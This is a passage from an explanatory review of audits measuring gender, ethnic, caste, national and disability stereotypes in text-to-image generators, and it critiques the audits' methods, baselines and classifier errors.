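Other audits of FLUX.1 reached very different results. Porikli and Porikli found that 98% of its pictures for well-paid roles such as doctor, scientist and politician showed men. The audits used different prompts and jobs, which may explain the contradiction.

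A much broader audit from August 2026 suggests that many associations persist when the setting changes. For *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) made 66,240 pictures of 92 roles with FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Their prompts named the role alone, placed the person in a related setting, or placed them in an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. GPT-5-mini labelled the pictures. Across the settings, politicians were men in 98–100% of each model's pictures, and carpenters in 97–100%. Flight attendants were women in 99–100%, compared with about 74% of real flight attendants in US data.

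Kolli and colleagues picked these roles as examples of persistent associations, so they aren't typical of all 92. Still, for these roles, adding detail to the prompt changed the background but not the person's sex. This answers one objection to audits with bare prompts, that real users write more detailed ones.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* tests whether the problem is going away by comparing four versions of Stable Diffusion. It used ten jobs historically dominated by men and ten historically dominated by women, with five prompts for each job, such as "a headshot of a firefighter". Each version made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in them as men.

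| Version | Men shown | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall, ten historically female jobs | Average distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |

The shortfalls are in percentage points, relative to women's share of the US workforce in the same jobs. According to the audit's abstract, the models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average, but this range combines two measures. The averages over all 20 jobs are 20 to 31 points. The 46-point figure is for Stable Diffusion XL on historically female jobs only.

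Whether the newest of the four versions is fairer than the oldest depends on the benchmark. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more women than version 1.5 and came closer to the real workforce, but its typical job was just as far from equal shares of men and women, because drawing more women as nurses or receptionists moves it towards the workforce and away from parity. Nearly all of its improvement on XL came from historically female jobs, where the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. Judging by the audit's totals, the share in historically male jobs fell only from about 96.5% to 95%. It also drew pilots as men more often than any earlier version did.

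There is good reason to doubt the claim that 57.6% of the people pictured in historically female jobs were men. DeepFace classified 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 nurses from the same model, and Kolli and colleagues found about 1%.

This seems more likely to come from DeepFace mistaking many women for men than from differences in wording. The auditors had turned off its requirement to find a face before assigning a label, and they made the pictures at a fairly low resolution. Wording could still explain some of it, because a prompt for a nurse "at work" may produce a picture that includes a male patient or colleague, and the software may pick the wrong face. But Kolli and colleagues also put nurses in workplaces and still got women.

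One of the auditors checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. At that 4% error rate, DeepFace would have mislabelled 320 of the 8,000 pictures. If all 320 showed women in historically female jobs whom DeepFace had labelled as men, the 57.6% male share would drop to 49.6%, which is no longer a majority. If DeepFace mislabelled nurses as often as the other two audits suggest, the true figure could be lower still.

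A correction of this size would not remove the overall lean towards men, since taking 4 points off 76.4% still leaves 72.4%. The trend between versions is less certain, because some of the apparent improvement in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium might come from clearer faces that DeepFace reads more accurately. "No steady improvement" is still a fair summary, since skew does not decline consistently in any column, but the exact size of each change is too uncertain to be given much weight.

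The audit also reports that results became more sensitive to phrasing. The share of men for a given job had a standard deviation across the five phrasings of 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in 3 Medium. With 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone can produce a spread of up to 11 points, so part of this sensitivity is noise. Even so, an auditor should try several phrasings before concluding anything about a job.

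DeepFace labelled 56.7% of the people in version 1.5's images as white, and 62.0% of those in 3 Medium's. *Newer Is Not Fairer* doesn't compare these shares with the workforce, so they show a slight increase between the models but not whether either overrepresents white people relative to the workforce.

### Traits, status and everyday life

Labour statistics don't cover traits such as intelligence, so auditors compare the images for one trait with those for another, or with an equal split between groups. Naik and Nushi found that words for competence, such as "intelligent", "strong-minded" and "rational", mostly produced men. Words for warmth, such as "affectionate" and "sensitive", had the strongest association with women. Prompts about caring and altruism produced more people over 60, while laziness, ambition and perfectionism were associated with young people.

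Porikli and Porikli grouped traits into positive ones, such as "smart", "successful" and "attractive", and negative ones, such as "ignorant" and "poor". Human raters labelled pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. Both models drew men more often for negative traits than for positive ones. In Stable Diffusion, about 61% of the people with positive traits were women and about 90% of those with negative traits were men. In Flux-1, men made up 67% of the people with positive traits and 88% of those with negative traits.

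However, the grouping obscures differences between traits. A high share of women among "positive" people could come mainly from "attractive", which would reflect a familiar stereotype about women, not a favorable view of their abilities. Naik and Nushi's split between competence and warmth is therefore more informative.

Ethnicity varied less between good and bad traits than between good and bad actions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Black people were 16% of those doing something positive, such as studying, and 45% of those doing something negative, such as fighting. People in well-paid roles were 70% white and 3% Latino, while those in low-paid roles were 43% white and 32% Latino. Flux-1 showed no such difference by pay, because nearly everyone in its images was white. A generator can thus avoid linking an ethnic group to low status by leaving that group out, which is a different representational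 harm.

Girrbach and colleagues found the same kind of division in scenes of daily life, across more than two million pictures from five models. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and human contact, and men in technical or physical work. Women also rarely appeared in scenes about money. Prompts about daily life matter because most requests for pictures of people probably don't mention a job.

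### The same prompt in other languages

Friedrich and colleagues translated prompts for 150 jobs and 20 adjectives from English into eight other languages and had native speakers check the results. They used five multilingual models to generate 100 pictures per prompt, over 1.8 million in total, and used FairFace to label them. In one example, the English word "doctor" and the German "Doktor" produced almost the same picture from the same random seed, but the person's apparent sex differed.

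The comparison is complicated because German, French, Spanish, Italian and Arabic have masculine and feminine words for most jobs, and by convention the masculine form also refers to people in general. An image of a man therefore fits one of the two ordinary meanings of "Doktor". To account for this, the researchers added three other kinds of prompt: descriptions that avoid the job title, explicitly feminine titles, and German titles with a "gender star", an asterisk meant to include everyone.

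According to TU Darmstadt's summary, *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), masculine job titles gave the most skewed results. Neutral descriptions and the gender star helped only slightly, and neutral wording made the images match the prompt less well. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women.

Grammar doesn't seem to be the main cause of the differences between languages. French and Spanish mark sex in job titles in the same way, yet the skew was substantially greater in Spanish. Uneven training data is a plausible cause, but the audit can't confirm it. Despite the paper's title, its MAD scores also can't show that the models "magnify" society's stereotypes, because the scores measure distance from equal shares. Showing amplification would require comparing the images with who actually does these jobs.

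The ethnicity of the people shown also changes with the language of the prompt. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, June 2026) audited five generators with English and German prompts for 151 jobs. The share of white faces rose from 68% in English to 97% in German for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and from 70% to 81% for Midjourney v6.1. For DALL-E 3, it stayed below half in both languages.

Some shift toward a local baseline may be reasonable, because a prompt in German is a clue about where the user lives. At 97%, however, the images show hardly any Germans of other backgrounds, and German speakers who want a picture for an international audience get the same narrow result.

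### Commercial products

The evidence on commercial products is thinner and less consistent. Two recent audits found that Midjourney shows more men than women. Klassert and colleagues found that more than 55% of the faces from version 6.1 were male in both languages tested. Kamali and colleagues got men in 82% of pictures when the prompt named the job and 66% when it described the job instead. For 15 jobs, the sex of the person pictured changed between the two prompts, in 13 cases from a man to a woman.

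With only one picture per prompt, some of those changes must be due to chance, though 13 of 15 would rarely go in the same direction by chance alone. Descriptions can also change the meaning. The one used for a doctor, "someone who helps people in hospital", fits a nurse equally well.

OpenAI's generators generally look more balanced on sex than the open models. Of the five systems that Klassert and colleagues tested, DALL-E 3 had the lowest MAD, at 0.195, compared with 0.381 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They conclude that no model reached the level of chance, but they made only four pictures per prompt, and their chance baseline assumes a spread suited to about 25. If they scored each prompt separately, a fair coin would get about 0.19, and DALL-E 3 would be barely distinguishable from it. OpenAI's prompt rewriting, which adds diversity to some requests, may explain why its generators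 look more balanced.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* includes a small test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. It averaged about 70% men, compared with about 84% for the four open versions of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 80% of its programmers, compared with 97–100% for Stable Diffusion, but all of its construction workers were men. The margins of error are around 20 points for several of these jobs. The auditors also chose the five jobs because Stable Diffusion had done worst on them, so almost any other generator would look better by comparison.

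Dai and colleagues provide the most relevant figures for the products of 2026. They used software to rate pictures generated from 1,831 neutral prompts about race, religion, jobs and other subjects, scoring how stereotyped each picture was on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 had the highest average of the four generators, at 3.49, followed by Qwen-Image at 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 at 3.16.

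These scores are not typical of ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidates and kept those for which Qwen-Image had leaned towards the stereotype. That selection was bound to raise Qwen-Image's average. GPT Image 2's score is more telling, because OpenAI's model was not used to choose the prompts and still scored higher. A leading commercial model therefore often shares an open model's stereotyped defaults. Nano Banana 2's lower score covers only the pictures it returned, and it refused many of the prompts most likely to cause trouble.

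This evidence also fits Balestri's test, in which two commercial products generated almost only white people for neutral prompts. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* covers 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, but it measures how attractive the people look and doesn't report who appears by default.

Commercial systems therefore seem to have a real advantage on some familiar job prompts, but their advantage on other prompts is doubtful. This could be because providers concentrated on the prompts that journalists and auditors try first, although none of these audits tests that explanation.

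### What the labels leave out

DeepFace has only two options for sex, as does FairFace in the way auditors use it, so audits that rely on them can't count non-binary people, whatever the generator draws. Vandewiele and colleagues, who labelled by eye, saw no androgynous figures in their pictures. Porikli and Porikli gave their raters an "other" option for sex, but the raters seldom chose it for more than a few percent of a category. Non-binary people are therefore missing from the counts both because auditors lack a label for them and because the generators draw people with exaggerated signs of one sex or the other. A better classifier would solve only the first problem, and even a perfect one couldn't identify a non-binary person who looks like a conventional man or woman.

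Ethnic labels are less reliable than labels for sex, and they vary between audits. Klassert and colleagues sorted every face into White, Black, Asian or Indian. DeepFace also has labels for Latino and Middle Eastern people, and Naik and Nushi used seven groups. About 23% of the faces DALL-E 3 generated from English prompts were labelled Indian in the four-way scheme, but some of them might be labelled Latino or Middle Eastern in another. The "white" percentages of audits that use different categories are therefore not directly comparable.

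Another mismatch is that people report their own sex and ethnicity in the labour surveys used as a baseline, while a classifier infers them from appearance. Someone who identifies as Black or Latino may be classified as white. Even photographs of the actual workforce, put through the same classifier, wouldn't reproduce the official figures exactly. Auditors could run that test to measure the error and make their comparisons more convincing.

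General-purpose models can reduce some errors but may introduce others. Kolli and colleagues asked three people to annotate 1,200 pictures and found that GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs about 83% of the time across all features, including clothing and setting. They acknowledge that the model's associations with jobs could affect its labels. If it associates nursing with women, it might label an unclear case, such as a nurse in a mask, as a woman. The audit would then overstate the skew, whereas DeepFace's apparent errors with nurses would understate it.

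### Whose workforce

Nearly all the amplification findings rest on US labour statistics. These are detailed and free, and much of the training data is American or at least in English. But people use the generators everywhere, and the mix of men and women in a job can differ widely between countries, so the same pictures could show amplification when compared with one country's workforce but match another's.

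Klassert and colleagues compared their five generators with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency and found no amplification. In technical and engineering work, four of the five drew a smaller share of men than the German workforce has. This seems at first to contradict most of the American comparisons.

Their comparison uses sectors too broad to settle the matter, since a sector in which some jobs came out all male and others all female could still match the official total. They also had to fit 151 jobs to the agency's categories as best they could. Their German prompts included explicitly feminine titles such as "Buchhalterin" (a female accountant), and the sector averages appear to count them, which would add women to the total without any change in the generators' defaults. On plain German titles, two of the five generators drew more than 80% men.

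Job titles can be ambiguous within a single country too. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives women's share among cleaners as 46%, an average of two official categories, janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Women made up 8–20% of the cleaners Stable Diffusion drew, which is about 9–21 points too low if the prompt means janitors and 69–81 points too low if it means maids. An early version of Stable Diffusion tested by Bianchi and colleagues erred the other way, drawing only feminine faces for "a person cleaning".

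The right baseline for "scientist" also depends on which scientists the user has in mind. Women are about 48% of scientists in the US data, but their share ranges from about 20% in physics to 75% in psychology. In images from the four versions of Stable Diffusion, women were between 1% and 18% of scientists. Unless DeepFace misclassified many faces, the images showed too few women even for a user thinking only of physicists.

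## Studies of how ethnic, national and other groups are portrayed

Counting faces does not show what people wear, where they are or what they are doing. A generator that drew as many women as men would do well in most of the audits described so far, even if it drew the men facing the camera squarely and the women smiling with their heads tilted.

Studies of portrayal report three faults. A generator can leave out members of a group unless the prompt names them. It can reduce a group to one image, such as a wheelchair for every disabled person. It can also show a group as inferior or sexualise it. These faults often occur together, but each needs its own evidence. Many of the prompts below name a nationality, a caste or a disability, so they aren't fully generic, but they don't specify clothing, setting or mood.

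### Missing from the default

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested what kind of person Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts when prompted for "a front-facing photo of a person". Their other prompts named a sex or nonbinary gender, one of six continents or 27 countries, or a combination of these. They generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts.

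They chose not to sort the faces by sex or ethnicity, since appearance can mislead. Instead, they measured how closely the pictures for one prompt resembled those for another. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how alike the pictures are. The score for two prompts is the average over all 2,500 pairs of pictures:

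$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{1}{50^2}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\frac{a_i\cdot b_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the embeddings of the pictures for prompts $A$ and $B$. A higher score means a closer resemblance.

| "A person" compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| a person from the USA | 0.77 |
| a person from Europe | 0.71 |
| a person from North America | 0.68 |
| a person from Oceania | 0.64 |
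| a person from Latin America | 0.49 |
| a person from Asia | 0.43 |
| a person from Africa | 0.41 |
| a person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |
| a man | 0.64 |
| a woman | 0.59 |
| a person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |

Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pairs of pictures by eye, and their ratings closely tracked the scores. They conclude that Stable Diffusion's default person is a light-skinned Western man.

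The evidence for "man" is weak because similarity scores don't measure how many pictures show men. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between two pictures of men, 0.60 between two pictures of women, and 0.58 between a picture of a man and one of a woman. If exactly half of the "person" pictures showed men, their average similarity would be (0.70 + 0.58)/2 = 0.64 to the pictures of men and (0.58 + 0.60)/2 = 0.59 to those of women, which are the scores in the table. The three starting values are invented, but they show that an evenly mixed set could produce these scores if the pictures of men varied less than those of women.

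Other versions of Stable Diffusion produce more pictures of women than of men. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked Stable Diffusion XL for a "color portrait photograph of a person" and got 56 women in 64 pictures.

The evidence for "light-skinned" and "Western" is much stronger. The gap between Europe and Africa is six times the gap between men and women, and the skin tones were clearly visible in the images. Balestri's finding that two newer products generated images of almost only white people is consistent with this.

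Ghosh and Caliskan also report that Indigenous people are absent from the pictures. The pictures for "a person from Oceania" resembled those of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) far more than those of Papua New Guineans (0.31). Australia has more than half of Oceania's population, so some of this difference would be expected from population alone. They found no Indigenous people in the pictures of Americans either, but acknowledge that this is harder to verify. Only about 1% of Americans identify solely as American Indian or Alaska Native, so a representative set of 50 pictures would include none more than half the time. New Zealand is a better test, since roughly one person in six there is Māori. Ghosh and Caliskan write that the New Zealanders looked like British colonisers, but they give no count.

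A default can also leave out some people within a country. In *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh (2024) used the same method to study caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 100 pictures for each prompt. The pictures for "a person from India" had a similarity of 0.77 to those for a high-caste person, 0.63 to those for a low-caste person, and only 0.37 to those for Dalits, whom the caste system long treated as "untouchable".

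That last figure exaggerates the difference between the people shown. The prompt asked for one person, but 81% of the Dalit pictures showed a crowd, and a crowd scene will differ from a portrait whoever is in it. The ordering of the other groups is more convincing because most of their pictures were portraits.

### Reduced to one image

National dress is the best documented cliché. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also called Nano Banana Pro) to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer in a park, and working on a laptop. A typical prompt was for "a candid photograph of a group of people" from the country, jogging. Each generator made one picture per nationality and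 activity, 2,060 in total.

Someone wore traditional clothing in 28.4% of the pictures. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Among activities, it was highest for cooking (44.7%) and lowest for laptop work (12.1%). Gemini's pictures of couples cooking showed people from 19 of the 21 Middle Eastern and North African countries in traditional dress.

Many people in parts of these regions wear such clothes every day, so a high share isn't necessarily wrong, and Alsudais doesn't compare it with what people there wear. A second measure largely avoids this problem, because few people anywhere exercise in unsuitable clothes such as robes or a suit. Someone did so in 15.9% of the jogging and soccer pictures, and this share also varied strongly by region. Gemini, the newer model, showed traditional dress a little less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%)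 but unsuitable clothes for exercise a little more often (18.2% against 13.6%), so there is no clear sign of progress.

Image generators can produce national stereotypes even when the prompt doesn't name a country. *SoS* (2026) tested prompts in different languages and checked the pictures for items from an existing list of national stereotypes. FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts contained 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for China. Its pictures from Finnish prompts contained none, but the only Finnish item on the list was the sauna. Finnish prompts often led to snowy forests, and Stable Diffusion included trees in more than 68% of its pictures. Checking pictures against a fixed list therefore misses any cliché that its compilers left out.

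Image generators tend to depict disabled people as wheelchair users. *Disability Representations* (2024) found wheelchairs in 98–100% of the pictures of "a disabled man" from each of four generators. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) cites figures showing that 28.7% of US adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Fewer than half of disabled adults therefore have a mobility impairment, and many of those who do can walk.

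Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this default in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, using 100 pictures per prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, the pictures for "a person with a disability" had an average similarity of 0.90 to those for mobility impairment, 0.82 to those for deafness and 0.81 to those for blindness. The pattern was weaker in DALL-E 3 (0.84, 0.79 and 0.80). Even the lowest of these scores is above the highest in Ghosh and Caliskan's table, although the pictures show people with different disabilities. Similarity scores are therefore useful for ranking prompts within a study, but not for comparing studies.

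The broadest evidence comes from Lichtenberg and colleagues, who made 119,680 pictures with 17 generators, including GPT-Image-1-mini and Google's Nano Banana. Each generator made 20 pictures for each of 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book". In every generator, prompts for disabled or mobility-impaired people produced mostly pictures with wheelchairs. Blind people were often shown wearing blindfolds. Old white women appeared 11.4 times as often when the prompt included "disabled" as when it mentioned no disability, while young white women appeared about a third as often.

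Lichtenberg and colleagues also measured variety directly, with the Vendi score:

$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The values $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. The resulting score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of picture in a set. A set of twenty pictures would score 1 if they were identical and 20 if they had nothing in common. When the researchers grouped all the pictures by appearance, the two groups full of wheelchairs scored 1.96 and the most varied group scored 2.86. Grouping similar pictures itself affects these scores, so the researchers' comparison by prompt is more reliable. In that comparison, "disabled" and "mobility impaired" reduced variety the most, relative to prompts that mentioned no disability.

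Generators also use symbols to depict other groups. In Ghosh's study, Dalits mostly appeared in crowds at what looked like protests, and 81% of the pictures contained blue, a colour associated with Dalit politics. In *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023), annotators examined 984 pictures from DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, made with prompts that put gender identity terms into ordinary phrases such as "person at a corporate event". Flags appeared in 18% of the pictures for "queer". "Two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for a gender role outside male and female, typically produced people in an approximation of traditional Indigenous dress. These generators are old, but a 2024 test by *Wired*, described in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), still found stereotypes such as purple hair in pictures of queer people from DALL-E 3,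 Midjourney and Sora.

Generated pictures also show more variety among people of some nationalities than others. Ghosh and Caliskan measured the variance in similarity between pictures generated from the same prompt. It was 0.10–0.12 for countries such as the United States, Britain and Germany, and below 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. A user who asks for several Germans will therefore tend to see different sorts of people, while several Ethiopians will look much the same.

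### Shown as inferior or sexualised

A stereotyped image is not always demeaning. *Disability Representations* found that DALL-E 3 and Midjourney showed nearly all disabled men in wheelchairs (98% and 100%, respectively), but 78% of Midjourney's disabled men looked sad, while none of DALL-E 3's did.

Poverty is the clearest sign of low status in Ghosh's pictures of caste. When the prompt added "at work", most people from India, and most of those with high-caste labels, sat at desks or on chairs with a laptop or notebook. Low-caste, Shudra, Dalit and Adivasi people laid bricks, carried loads or swept streets (Dalits and Adivasis fall outside the four traditional castes). None of the 800 pictures of these groups showed a sign of affluence, or even a collared shirt.

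If many people in these groups are poor and do manual work, that might justify showing them this way in most of the pictures, but not in all 800. If the pictures were independent, the generator's true rate of depicting affluent people would very probably be below 0.4%, by the formula used earlier for small samples.

Ghosh and Caliskan came across sexualisation by accident, when they noticed that Stable Diffusion's indecency filter had replaced many of their pictures of women from Latin America with black squares. They then ran the pictures through a classifier that estimates the likelihood that a picture falls into each of five categories, including "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic) and "neutral". They counted a set as indecent if its "sexy" score exceeded its "neutral" score.

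| Prompt | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| a woman from Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| a woman from Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| a woman from Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| a woman from Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| a woman from India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| a woman from the USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| a woman from Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| a woman from the UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| a woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| a woman from Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

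Ghosh and Caliskan describe a pattern of sexualised images of women of colour, naming Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. By their rule, only the four Latin American countries in the table qualify. Images of Egyptian women scored lower than those of American women, and images of Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than those of British women. The evidence therefore supports a claim only about Latin American women.

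The exact scores are also doubtful. A classifier of this kind normally splits a total probability of 1 between its categories, yet Colombia's two averages add up to 1.24. But the finding about Latin America doesn't depend on the scores alone. The separate filter blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. Ghosh and Caliskan also saw for themselves that American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American women emphasised breasts and hips.

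Ungless and colleagues found something similar for gender minorities. Actual or implied nudity appeared in 14% of the pictures for two-spirit people and 12% of those for trans people, both significantly more than when the prompt didn't mention trans status. But it also appeared in 8% of the pictures for "cisgender" (not trans) people. The researchers suspect that the word "gender" triggers some of the nudity, so stereotypes about trans people may not explain all of it.

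### Smiles, tilted heads and the size of the face

Pose can also convey lower status. Weinmann and colleagues generated 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025. The prompts specified "a man" for 384 of the portraits and "a woman" for another 384, so any difference between the men and the women in these portraits had to be in how the generators drew them.

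The table gives three measured cues. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. Weinmann and colleagues report it for the face and the tilt, and the value for smiling is calculated from their averages.

| Cue | Women | Men | $d$ | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture filled by the face | 10% | 13% | 0.66 | DALL-E 3, Midjourney |
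| Strength of smile (angle of the lips) | 16.6° | 14.0° | about 0.8 | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 7.7° | 5.6° | 0.35 | DALL-E 3, slightly in Stable Diffusion XL |

These differences are moderate, with a lot of overlap. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would have a larger face than a randomly chosen woman about 68% of the time, and the woman would have the more tilted head about 60% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice a two-degree tilt in one picture. Nearly everyone smiled in the images from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, but almost nobody did in those from Midjourney, so the comparison of smiles leaves Midjourney out.

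Psychologists care about these cues because of the stereotype content model, a theory that people judge social groups mainly on warmth (friendly, trustworthy) and competence (intelligent, confident). Women are stereotyped as warm and men as competent. In earlier experiments, people judged unsmiling faces more dominant than smiling ones. A tilted head is part of a submissive pose, and painters have shown women with tilted heads more than men since the 14th century. Facial prominence affects how competent a person seems, and showing more of the body and less of the face draws attention away from the person's mind.

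Weinmann and colleagues found a more obvious effect when they put the stereotype in the prompt. Women made up 73.4% of the pictures for "person", 71.4% for "warm person" and 23.4% for "competent person". None of Stable Diffusion XL's 64 pictures for "competent person" showed a woman. Adding "competent" raised men's share from 27% to 77%, which multiplied the odds of a man by nine. Adding "warm" made no significant difference, so only the competence half of the stereotype appeared in the counts.

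The argument that pose conveys status has two weaknesses. Weinmann and colleagues didn't show their pictures to viewers, so they infer the effect on viewers from research on other images. Women also smile more than men in school yearbooks and news photographs, so the generators may be reproducing a difference found in real photographs without exaggerating it. The face sizes and head tilts also have long precedents in paintings and photographs.

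### What can be measured without the group's judgement

Outsiders can establish that a group is missing from generated images if its members are recognisable and there is a defensible baseline for comparison. Skin tone is usually recognisable, at least roughly, but sexual orientation seldom is. Caste isn't recognisable in individual pictures, which is why Ghosh had to compare whole sets of them.

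Software can also measure whether a group's pictures are all alike, but it is much worse at deciding whether a repeated detail is a stereotype. Alsudais had three automated scorers rate how well each picture matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although no prompt asked for it. GPT-4.1 mini's averages were 80.0 with traditional dress and 74.4 without it. When Alsudais removed the country from the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini and one other scorer gave higher scores to pictures with ordinary clothes. Similarly, CLIP matched "disabled" best to pictures with wheelchairs. A developer who used these scores to choose pictures would favor stereotyped ones.

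A person who recognises the symbol may still not know what it means to the group. Blue is the colour of a party founded by B. R. Ambedkar, who championed Dalit rights, and many Dalits choose to march under it. Queer people may welcome a rainbow flag just as much. Such symbols are a problem because they appear when nobody asked for them, and Dalits and queer people are better placed to say how serious the problem is.

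Judgements of inferiority depend more on who makes them than counts of nudity or bare feet do. Lichtenberg and colleagues tried to score warmth and competence with software, measuring whether the CLIP model placed a picture closer to words like "confident" and "smart" or to words like "lazy" and "ignorant". Pictures of disabled and mobility-impaired people scored lowest on both traits. But if CLIP associates wheelchairs with incompetence, even a dignified portrait of a wheelchair user would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that such models have biases and that no disabled people rated the pictures.

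Tian and colleagues compared two generators' pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and got opposite results from software and human raters. Software classified the overall mood as negative in 99.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88% of DALL-E 3's. But three human raters, shown pairs of pictures, chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Agreement between the raters was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters also weren't selected for any experience of disability, so their judgements can't be taken as those of the people portrayed.

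A checklist can make such judgements more systematic. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) has raters answer separate questions about clothing, skin tone, food and other features, including whether the pictures suggest inferiority or superiority. The answers still depend on the rater. Ungless and colleagues found that pictures of transgender people often combined typically feminine and masculine features, such as long hair and a beard. They point out that some trans people look like this and that others may feel misrepresented. A developer cannot determine which view a particular trans person would take by measuring the pictures.

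## Experiments on the generators: causes of the skew and attempts to correct it

Counting the people in a generator's pictures can show how few women it draws as surgeons, but it can't explain why. Researchers with access to the training data or the model's components can test explanations by comparing the skew in the pictures with the skew in the data, or by changing one component and checking whether the pictures change. Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion and a few other open models, and most of it covers only men and women.

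### Imbalance in the training pictures

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned web pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in one of these datasets and label about 200 million of them. About 42% looked like men, 35% looked like women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. For more than half of the people, the software could not assign an ethnicity.

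A lean of 42 to 35 toward men is far too small to explain a model that draws only male surgeons. The words that accompany each group in the captions matter more. Relative to their share of the dataset, men appeared 57% more often in pictures whose captions contained words about crime, Black people 51% more often, people who looked Middle Eastern about three times as often, and white people 22% less often.

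To test whether such associations carry over into generated pictures, the researchers compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for more than 2,000 social-role words, such as "sailor" and "client". The correlation across words was 0.80, so a linear fit to the training shares accounted for about 64% of the variation in the generated shares.

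This correlation is good evidence that the data matters, but it doesn't show that the data causes 64% of the skew in any particular job. It also doesn't show whether the model amplifies the skew, because the correlation would be just as high if the model doubled every imbalance. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions linked the tested words to non-white people.

### What captions leave unsaid

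Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested amplification directly. For 62 jobs, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the job. They then generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Their measure for a job $o$ is

$$A_o = |G_o - 50| - |T_o - 50|$$

where $G_o$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T_o$ the percentage in the training pictures. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, which gives an amplification of 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

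However, a difference between prompts and captions inflates this figure. Caption writers tend to mention sex when it is unusual for the job. The captions mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 pictured mechanics are women. Removing the captions that mention sex leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women are only 10% of the people captioned simply as mechanics. A model that learned this share perfectly would draw 10% women for "a mechanic", and a researcher who compared that with the full 20% would report amplification. This account closely fits the data on engineers, where women were 40% of those whose captions mentioned sex and 10% of the others, the same share as in the generated pictures.

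Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the comparison in steps:

| Training pictures compared | Apparent amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 | 7.97 |
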